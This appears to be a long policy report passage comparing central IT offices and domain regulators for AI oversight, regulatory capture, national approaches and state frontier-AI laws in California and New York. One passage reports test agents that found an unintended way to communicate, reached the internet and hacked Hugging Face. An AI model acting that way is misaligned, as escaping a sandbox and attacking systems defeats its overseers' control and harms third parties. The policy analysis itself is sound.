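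At least one study has tested the theory on a real case. Marín Uribe and Sicotte looked at how investors reacted when the US government split its maritime agency in two. Investors treated the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as the theory predicts. Their reaction shows what they expected, but not whether the new agencies were actually tougher.

Utah's prescription pilots have only a weak version of this protection, because the two offices that approved them share a boss.

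### One regulator for one industry

A state's many domain regulators don't split oversight of a life insurer in this way, because the insurer mostly deals with one of them, the insurance department. The medical board won't catch what that department misses. A software vendor that sells to several industries does face several regulators, though mostly through its customers.

A narrow regulator may even be easier to win over than a general one. Baker compares the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates one industry, with the FTC, which covers most of the economy. Both are independent, bipartisan commissions. Large companies such as AT&T and Comcast keep staff in Washington to follow the FCC because they deal with it constantly. Most firms rarely deal with the FTC, so they have less reason to build a relationship with it. Critics of the FTC tend to accuse it of being slow rather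 than captured.

The FCC also regulated cable television in the 1960s and 1970s to protect broadcasters, according to research that Baker cites. A medical board could similarly protect doctors by restricting AI that competes with them.

Laws that cover many industries can also make capture harder. In Senate testimony, the law professor Nicholas Bagley said that the economy-wide health and safety laws Congress passed in the 1970s made it much harder to argue that industries had acquired federal regulation for their own benefit. But he noted that industry groups are still far better organized than the public.

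Baker thinks the narrow and general regulators work best together. In 2011 AT&T proposed to buy T-Mobile, a rival phone company, and lobbied the FCC heavily. But the Justice Department was also reviewing the deal, and its power to compel evidence gave the FCC information it might not otherwise have had. Another large wireless company objected, so the FCC heard more than one view from the industry. This is one former official's account of a few cases, but it fits the invented example, in which a second examiner helps if the vendor has to satisfy both.

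State attorneys general could play the Justice Department's part in AI oversight, except where legislators have limited their role, as Texas did for insurance.

### When the overseer is also the customer

AI companies have less to gain from a central IT office than from a domain regulator, because the office doesn't license them. They do want to sell to it, though. The office buys AI for the state and encourages agencies to use it, and it also writes the rules for using it safely.

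Carrigan and Poole reviewed research on agencies that regulate and do other work. When an agency has several goals, its staff must decide which comes first, which tends to weaken their focus and effort. Some evidence suggests that combining regulation with other work causes more trouble than combining other kinds of work. Agencies may also favor goals that are easy to measure. An IT office can count the employees who use an AI assistant much more easily than the mistakes its rules prevented.

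New York's central IT office, ITS, has gone further than buying AI and built an assistant called AI Pro, which runs on Google's Gemini model, according to *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026), an opinion article by a policy researcher. In April 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that AI Pro would expand from a pilot with 1,200 people to the whole state workforce of more than 100,000. ITS also writes the state's AI policy, which the state comptroller had criticized a year earlier.

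ITS and Google's public sector business announced a two-year partnership in February 2025. New York's standard contract clauses for AI bar vendors from training on state data, require 90 days' notice before a deployment and let the state demand independent audits. Those clauses may cover the Google partnership, but Sofi found nothing about this in the public announcements, and employees can't check.

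Suppose AI Pro leaves an important fact out of its summary of a benefits case, and a caseworker reports the error. If another agency had built the tool, ITS could order a review with little to lose. But ITS would have to investigate its own product, which the governor had just promoted to the whole workforce. Sofi doesn't accuse ITS of hiding faults, but ITS would have a reason to play them down.

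Dependence on the vendor makes this worse. Once 100,000 people use Gemini at work, ITS can't easily threaten to drop Google, and it relies on Google to explain how the model handles what employees type. New Jersey has more bargaining power because it has already switched suppliers and can credibly threaten to do so again. Its assistant first used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and in March 2026 the state rebuilt it with Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. About 20,000 employees have used the assistant through an open-source interface that the state controls, for about $1 per user per month.

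Pennsylvania gave employees some influence over its AI tools. In 2025, before it expanded ChatGPT to 3,000 employees, the state signed an agreement with a union that represents nearly 10,000 of its workers. The agreement prohibits using AI in disciplinary decisions. Like the wireless company that objected to AT&T's merger, a union has its own reasons to notice problems and is organized enough to complain about them.

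An IT office could also put its product and policy staff in separate divisions. Carrigan and Poole warn that this can sacrifice shared information, the main benefit of combining the two jobs. The people who built AI Pro probably know more about its faults than a reviewer who has only read a risk form.

### Pressure from the governor

A central IT office also answers to the governor, who may want a faster rollout or a friendlier relationship with a technology company than the public would. Political appointees can change an agency quickly. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a general counsel with pro-industry views to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Carrigan and Poole report that the number of lawsuits it filed fell almost immediately, and rose just as abruptly when the general counsel left.

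Political control also has benefits. Voters can remove a governor but not a CIO, and an office that no elected official can control may come to favor the industry it deals with every day.

Domain regulators face political pressure too, since governors appoint many insurance commissioners and some states elect them. A 2007 study by Grace and Phillips, quoted by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, found the strongest effect among commissioners who later sought higher office. The researchers thought these commissioners wanted the industry's support for their campaigns. Political pressure can therefore lead to capture by industry, as well as being a separate risk.

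The federal government's AI testing center has come under closer political control. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

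In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please technology companies. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

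Outsiders would struggle to tell if the critics were right, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, whereas the federal auto safety regulator publishes its crash-test data. The new reporting arrangement may not be why CAISI stopped, since members of Congress were already asking about the missing reports in August. But according to The Information, the commerce secretary had invited the two White House officials to help manage the center as early as the spring.

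CAISI also lacks a permanent director who could resist pressure. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A governor could similarly fire a state AI officer whose post is based on a CIO's directive, probably with less publicity.

### Ball's case against a single AI regulator

The policy researcher Dean Ball thinks a new agency just for AI would be easier to capture than either central IT offices or domain-specific regulators. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would know less than the companies it oversaw and would tend to defer to them. But he is more worried about capture by other lobbies, because technology companies have rarely asked for regulation that keeps out competitors.

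AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies. Each group could press a general AI regulator for rules that slow AI down, such as requiring a licensed professional to review its work. Ball calls such a regulator a "legal chokepoint", a single place where every group can try to block the technology. He thinks such rules are political choices that legislators should make openly. He also objects that government regulation is a monopoly, that agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and that Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI regulator.

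The US has never had a single AI regulator, so this is a prediction, and the evidence so far supports only parts of it. OpenAI is a partial exception to his claim about technology companies. Its chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company has more recently urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. A license could protect the companies that already have one, as Stigler would have expected. But a company may also want a competent tester because accidents at a competitor would hurt the whole industry.

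A chokepoint could also arise within a single field. The members of Utah's medical licensing board who opposed the state's AI prescription pilot may have been protecting patients, protecting doctors' work, or both. If the board had held a veto, they could have blocked the AI only in medicine, whereas a general regulator that gave in to the same pressure could block AI in every field.

The worry that central IT offices are underfunded is well founded, but domain regulators are short of money and staff too, so underfunding isn't a reason to prefer regulators.

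Leaving the hard choices to legislators wouldn't remove the pressure either, because industries lobby them too. Baker points out that when an agency makes a bad decision because an industry complained to Congress, it is Congress that has been captured. Ball proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies, an idea he takes partly from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). These bodies would have a capture problem too, since AI companies could choose which one to use, like the vendor in the last row of the table.

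Ball's argument applies less to a central IT office, which can't stop a private company from releasing a model. A doctors' group would gain little by lobbying California's Department of Technology over software that private clinics use. That could change if purchasing rules start to work like licenses. If California adopted the vendor certifications that Governor Newsom has asked officials to recommend, a company that couldn't get one might lose the state's business and some private customers who also relied on the certifications. Both the company and its competitors would have a reason to lobby the office that decided which vendors to certify.

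## What have national governments chosen?

National governments choose whether to write one law for all AI or separate rules for particular uses, and whether to give enforcement to one body or to many. People often treat these as a single choice. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the EU and China on the first choice, calling rules that cover nearly every use of AI "horizontal" and rules for particular uses "vertical".

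The EU's AI Act, then a draft, was mostly horizontal. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behavior. It set detailed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and police work, required some transparency about chatbots, and left everything else to voluntary measures. China had written separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, each including a rule that would not make sense for the other technology. The first barred delivery apps from overworking their drivers, and the second required consent from people whose faces or voices the software altered.

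Carnegie concluded that neither a single broad law nor a set of separate rules could work alone. One law can't set precise requirements for every use, so the EU left the details to standards bodies, regulators and courts. Separate rules duplicate work, so China built one registry where developers covered by either of two regulations had to file information about their algorithms.

The EU and China have kept to their approaches. The EU adopted its act in 2024, while China added rules for generative AI in 2023 and for labeling AI-made content in 2025. But Carnegie's terms describe rules, and a government's choice of rules doesn't determine who enforces them. Dozens of authorities enforce the EU's single law, while the Cyberspace Administration of China is the lead enforcer for most of China's many regulations.

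| | Who can act against a private firm | What the center does |
|---|---|---|
| **UK** | Existing regulators, each under its own laws | Supports and coordinates regulators, without power to direct them on AI |
| **EU** | National authorities for most AI, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models and helps national authorities agree |
| **US** | Federal domain regulators, the FTC and the states | Sets priorities for agencies and negotiates voluntary pledges with companies |
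| **Australia** | Existing regulators | Sets rules for the federal government's own AI |
| **Japan** | Existing ministries and regulators | Sets strategy and can investigate, but can't fine a firm under the AI law |
| **South Korea** | The science ministry under the AI law, and existing regulators under theirs | The science ministry writes the AI law's detailed rules as well as enforcing them |

### Britain's shared principles

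In a March 2023 white paper, a formal policy proposal, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority would apply them to banks, for example, and the Information Commissioner's Office to personal data.

The principles have no legal force. A regulator can punish a firm for an unfair AI system only if an existing law makes the unfairness illegal. The white paper suggested that regulators might later get a legal duty to consider the principles, but Parliament hasn't created one.

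The UK government set up a support team in its science and technology department to monitor risks across the economy and look for gaps between regulators. In February 2024 it promised £10 million to help regulators build their skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Split evenly among the 13 or more regulators with responsibilities for AI, the £10 million would be less than £800,000 each.

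Critics expected gaps and overlaps. Kaleka (2024), in *The AI Gambit*, pointed out that a medical AI system could face strict rules while an identical system in marketing faced weak ones. That may be reasonable, since a mistake in an advertisement does less harm than one in a diagnosis. His concern about general-purpose models is more serious, because several regulators could have some claim to the same model without any of them being clearly responsible for it. He also noted that Scotland and Wales control their own health and education policy, so AI rules in those fields could differ within the UK.

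A case in early 2026 tested the arrangement. Users of the social network X had been using Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI, to produce sexualized images of real people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January under the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner's Office opened its own in February under data protection law. So two domain regulators were able to act against a general-purpose product within weeks of the scandal, without an AI law. But Ofcom said the Online Safety Act didn't cover every kind of chatbot, which left its power over Grok's separate app in doubt. Ministers promised to close the gap.

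Successive UK governments have considered a broader law. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't introduced a dedicated AI bill. In September 2026 a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume" the existing framework will always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026).

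By December the British government wanted an international agreement on AI regulation first and planned to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek one in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could take a long time, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a new AI regulator instead.

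In October 2026 the British government proposed giving itself a new power through an extra clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill is mainly about the regulators that enforce cybersecurity rules in fields such as energy and water. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes it, central government will have power over AI developers without a separate AI law.

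### One European law and its many enforcers

The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states. Each country names the authorities that enforce most of it, and they can fine companies that break the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, so a national authority that finds a problem in a model behind a local product has to refer that problem to the Commission.

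The act arrived in stages, and some of them are late:

- **February 2025:** The bans on uses such as social scoring took effect.
- **August 2025:** Developers of general-purpose models came under duties to document their models, among other things. Member states were also supposed to have named their authorities by then, but many missed the deadline.
- **August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
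- **December 2027:** The duties for most high-risk systems are due to start, 16 months later than planned.
- **August 2028:** The same duties are due to start for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

The Commission proposed the last two delays in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. In 2023, Carnegie had called these standards a key piece of the act because they turn its general duties into requirements that engineers can follow. It also warned that industry had historically driven the standards process, and that a fixed law for a changing technology was unlikely to hold up. EU legislators have been willing to amend the act, though so far mostly to give companies more time.

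In 2025, Ireland named 15 authorities to enforce AI rules. Most are existing domain regulators, such as the Central Bank of Ireland, the medicines regulator and the media regulator. In February 2026, the government published an outline bill that would add a central AI office to coordinate the authorities and give them access to specialists. The 15 authorities would keep their powers.

Spain created a single agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, by decree in August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act became law. The agency started work in A Coruña in 2024 and has mostly helped companies prepare for the act. In December 2025 it published practical guides that drew on a test program in which companies tried out the act's requirements on 12 high-risk systems.

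Under a Spanish draft law from March 2025, the country's AI agency would oversee most AI. The data protection authority would supervise many biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits, and financial supervisors would be responsible for AI in their fields.

Suppose a company sells two AI products in Ireland and Spain, one that sets health insurance premiums and one that ranks job applicants. The act counts both as high-risk. Financial supervisors would oversee the insurance product, the Central Bank in Ireland and the insurance directorate in Spain. The Workplace Relations Commission would probably oversee the hiring product in Ireland, and the AI agency would probably do so in Spain. The Irish body knows more about employment and the Spanish one should know more about AI, so each would probably need help with the other subject.

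The two countries can't yet show which arrangement works better, because the duties for these products don't start until December 2027. The EU will then offer an unusually good comparison, because 27 governments will be enforcing the same text. Carnegie expected national regulators to differ in how they read the act and how much they could do, and the bank examiner study suggests they would differ even with similar staff.

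### The US and its existing agencies

The US federal government has chosen to rely on the agencies it already has. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 was a strategy that mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, such as removing rules that slow AI down. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. These advise against creating a new federal body to oversee AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, and *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, noted that they contain little about the risks of the most advanced models.

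Legal power over private firms therefore stays with bodies such as the FDA and NHTSA, which have both lost many staff since 2024. Carnegie warned in 2023 that giving domain regulators broad principles could produce no binding rules unless the regulators also got money and some pressure to write them. Something close to that had happened after the 2019 AI order, when most agencies missed the deadline for their required plans. Carnegie also noted that rules an agency makes on its own are easy to reverse. For example, the requirement to explain algorithmic credit decisions changed between the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

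The White House has direct authority over the government's own systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 order on advanced AI gave several federal bodies tasks and deadlines, some as short as 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. A president, like a governor, needs a statute to go further.

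President Trump signed another order on September 29, 2026, but it only tells the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The more important document that day was an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

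The voluntary safety pact that Trump and AI company CEOs signed doesn't give any agency new powers. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as intended, and to keep their AI from breaking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but didn't say who would be on it.

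### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The US federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI rules than into writing its own. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Trump tried another route that December, with an order that criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up several kinds of pressure:

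- The Justice Department had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The FCC had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones, and the FTC had to explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws.

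ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states had kept legislating anyway. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that none of these moves had become a statute as of late November.

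Lawsuits may have influenced Colorado's decision to replace its broad AI law. The state passed that law in 2024, separately from the insurance law behind its test for unfair discrimination. In 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending and before any court had ruled, it replaced the AI law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, because Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law even when he signed it.

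### Which state rules would survive?

The December order told White House officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but barred them from proposing to override state rules on "procurement and use of AI". The March recommendations kept this exception. It matters for the choice between a central IT office and domain regulators because a state could lose some of its rules for private firms while keeping all of its CIO's rules for agencies.

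The order applies the exception only to the proposed law, not to the Justice Department's task force or the list of onerous laws, so the department could still try to sue over a purchasing rule. California's proposed vendor certifications might draw a challenge because they would make companies explain their policies on harmful bias. The state would have a good defense, since courts usually give states more freedom as buyers than as regulators.

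In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced part of that effort as the FRONTIER Act, which would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

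In exchange, states couldn't put new duties on developers in those three areas, but they would keep their general laws, purchasing rules and rules for companies that use AI. The table applies the March recommendations and the July bill to four kinds of state rule. Some of the answers are guesses, because neither text names these rules.

| State rule | White House recommendations | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
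| **Oregon's policy for agencies that use AI** | Survives | Survives |
| **An old ban on unfair insurance prices, applied to an AI model** | Probably survives, as a general law | Survives, as a general law |
| **Texas's ban on automated denials of health care** | Unclear, because it restricts the use of AI for something a person may lawfully do | Probably survives, as a rule for companies that use AI |
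| **A new duty for frontier developers to report incidents** | Overridden, if it counts as regulating AI development | Overridden |

The third row matters most to domain regulators. The White House wants to stop states from restricting AI in activities that would be legal without it. CSET asked whether this covers AI decisions in health care and employment, which the recommendations leave unclear. A doctor working for an insurer may lawfully decide that a treatment isn't necessary, so the insurer could argue that Texas has no right to forbid software from doing the same. Texas could cite a 1945 federal law that protects state insurance regulation from general federal statutes, but Congress could write an exception to that law.

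The White House version would therefore favor the CIO route, but only by weakening the alternative. The central IT office would gain no power over private insurers. A state that lost its ban could still write the same rule into contracts for its Medicaid plans and its employees' health insurance, where it is the customer, but other insurers could let software decide.

The FRONTIER Act would leave the balance between CIOs and domain regulators mostly alone, because it focuses on developers. Its limits on state rules may loosen further. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stronger ones. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there.

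Senators have discussed a draft bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (September 2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether such a bill would hurt domain regulators depends on its exceptions.

### Australia's two levels

In September 2024, Australia's federal government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in every field, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 left them out. The plan relied instead on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to advise them. Oversight of the government's own AI systems is more centralized. Since 2024, its Digital Transformation Agency has required most federal agencies to name an official accountable for AI and to publish a statement on how they use it.

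New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has an arrangement closer to an American CIO's office. Its Office for AI is part of Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, and answers to the chief information and digital officer of the Department of Customer Service. The office writes operational policy on AI and applies the state's AI assessment framework across government, according to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*. A separate AI Review Committee looks at high-risk projects, giving the state a second reviewer that New York's ITS lacked when it built and promoted its own AI assistant.

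The Office for AI also has to help agencies adopt AI, so it has the same mixed duties as ITS. The systems that could come before it range from a bushfire prediction tool to NSWEduChat, a generative AI assistant for teachers. It would have no authority over a similar assistant bought by a private school.

The New South Wales office came out of a year-long parliamentary inquiry. iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'* reported that the committee wanted a chief AI officer for the whole state and others in individual departments, and that it asked the government to consider a public register of automated decisions. The state took more than a year to set up the office and gave it an initial term of two years, which is short for a body that must win every department's cooperation.

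The committee was also "convinced of the necessity" of reviewing state law to find where existing rules don't cover AI. This part of the inquiry mattered most for private firms. The review isn't among the tasks that iTnews listed for the new office. A digital agency could organize it, but would depend on the insurance, health and transport regulators to identify what their laws don't cover.

Australia has central rules for government AI but only older laws for private firms, roughly like a US state without AI laws. Australian governments used the New South Wales framework as a foundation for a shared national approach to AI in public services. Central IT offices can copy each other's rules fairly easily because they oversee much the same thing.

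### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea passed very different general AI laws within about six months of each other. Japan's law, passed in May 2025, mostly promotes AI. It created a headquarters of the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, to write a national AI plan. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the law sets no fines. Ministries still regulate medicine, finance and other fields under their existing laws.

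This gives Japan a center with a great deal of political authority but very little legal power over companies. A ministry would be taking a risk if it ignored the prime minister's plan, but a company that ignored the government's guidance would mainly risk bad publicity, unless it had also broken another law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, and requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it, so one ministry has power over AI in fields that other regulators also oversee. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large AI company. The ministry said it would hold off on fines for at least a year to give companies time to adjust.

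South Korea's science ministry regulates AI and is also responsible for developing the country's technology industry, a dual role that insurance commissioners don't usually have. The ministry would count a successful AI company as an achievement, so it may be reluctant to penalize one. Because of the grace period, outsiders won't be able to judge from its fines whether it is until 2027 at the earliest.

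## Who should oversee the companies that build the most capable models?

Neither central IT offices nor domain-specific regulators are well suited to overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies aren't government agencies, so a central IT office can set terms only for the models the state buys. One company's model may help an insurer price policies, a hospital write up notes and a bank answer its customers, but the company needs no license from the regulators of those fields.

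Some of the danger also arises before a model has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. No insurer, hospital or state department was using the research model, so neither a domain regulator nor a CIO had any power over it.

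The EU has given oversight of the companies that build the most capable models to the European Commission. Congress hasn't given it to anyone, and several US states have stepped in. California and New York use the same thresholds to decide which companies their laws cover. Under both laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, and a developer counts as large if its revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. In New York, a company that only uses or builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, according to the law firm DWT's alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

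### California splits the job

California has the most companies to oversee. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies there.

California's main law on these companies, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer reports serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. It also sends the office a summary of any risks it has found in its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it names, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The attorney general enforces the law, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

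*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who write detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, but serious harm may occur if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. The researchers think California still needs more capacity for testing models, better information on serious incidents, and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human input.

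Checking is difficult because few people know enough to do it, and they are in demand everywhere. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who has criticized the idea of a single AI regulator, advised on the report and now works at OpenAI.

Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 give outsiders part of the job of checking AI systems. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations with the technical skill to review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

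Both systems belong to the Government Operations Agency, the parent of the Department of Technology. This is the closest any state has come to putting frontier developers under its IT leadership, though the agency will approve inspectors rather than test models itself. An earlier version of SB 813 would instead have created an AI standards and safety commission within the Business and Consumer Services Agency, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

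Newsom's order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1 for a second set of duties, apparently the auditor registry. It also asked the agency whether the legislature should make four changes to the law:

- Large developers would have to host verification organizations in their labs for regular audits.
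- A verification organization's standards would govern independent checks of the safety documents that companies file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", with regular outside tests to make sure it works.
- Companies would have to report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Like any governor's order, Newsom's couldn't itself impose these duties on private companies. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

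### The November recommendations

The agency's answer went beyond the four questions. It recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

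| Power in California | Who holds it, or would hold it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Receive incident reports and risk summaries** | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| **Sue developers that break SB 53** | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| **Set criteria for verification organizations** | Government Operations Agency | Due by May 1, 2027 |
| **Register AI auditors** | Government Operations Agency | Apparently due by December 1, 2027 |
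| **Set baseline standards** | The state, through an office the legislature would have to choose | Recommended |
| **Order an emergency shutdown** | The state, through an office the legislature would have to choose | Recommended |
| **Cap recursive self-improvement** | The state, through an office the legislature would have to choose | Recommended |

The last three powers need a statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

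The choice of office matters most for the shutdown power. The Government Operations Agency will know the verification organizations but doesn't normally respond to emergencies. The Office of Emergency Services does, and it already receives the incident reports, but the 15 days that SB 53 normally allows for a report would be far too long in an emergency. The attorney general would usually have to persuade a judge before acting. The California DMV's power to restrict driverless cars immediately and hold the hearing afterwards is a useful precedent.

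Whoever held the power would also need to know when to use it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without them, an official could respond to a false alarm by shutting down a service that millions of people use, or wait until a shutdown no longer helped.

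A cap on self-improvement would be even harder to enforce. A regulator can see when a company releases a model, but companies use AI to design the next model in internal research. The proposal to place verification organizations inside the labs would give the state observers there.

If developers can choose their own verifiers, the verifiers could be captured in the same way as the competing private bodies that Hadfield and Clark proposed. (Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the November report.) California could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers to companies or having a second verifier repeat some of the tests.

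### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York chose a domain regulator whose field does not include AI companies. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), part of the final text, places the responsible office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office answers to the department's head.

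The Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, as DWT points out, so it has experience with technical rules and confidential reports. Narayan suggests another advantage, that financial regulators already have a secure platform for sharing information between states, which New York could use to share developers' safety reports without a new law.

From January 1, 2027, a large developer can't build, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must include names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the office that receives it can ask for more. This requirement is much weaker than a license. Nothing in that section lets the office turn away a company because its model is dangerous.

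The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company the section covers. Large developers must share the office's running costs, and the office can also recover a company's unpaid share. The fees may pose less risk of regulatory capture than DIGIT's constant dealings with a few very large companies, which put it in a position much like the FCC's.

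The attorney general can sue for larger penalties, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) caps at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own framework. Ordinary New Yorkers can't sue under the act. The section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but doesn't face these fines for failing to do so.

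New York and California differ in three ways that affect how much their officials will learn.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Who can change the schedule for risk summaries** | The developer, if the new schedule is reasonable | The developer and the office, by agreement |
| **Power to write further rules** | The agency that oversees SB 53 has no broad power | The office can write rules as needed |

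The third difference could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. New York's act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no reported harm on that scale.

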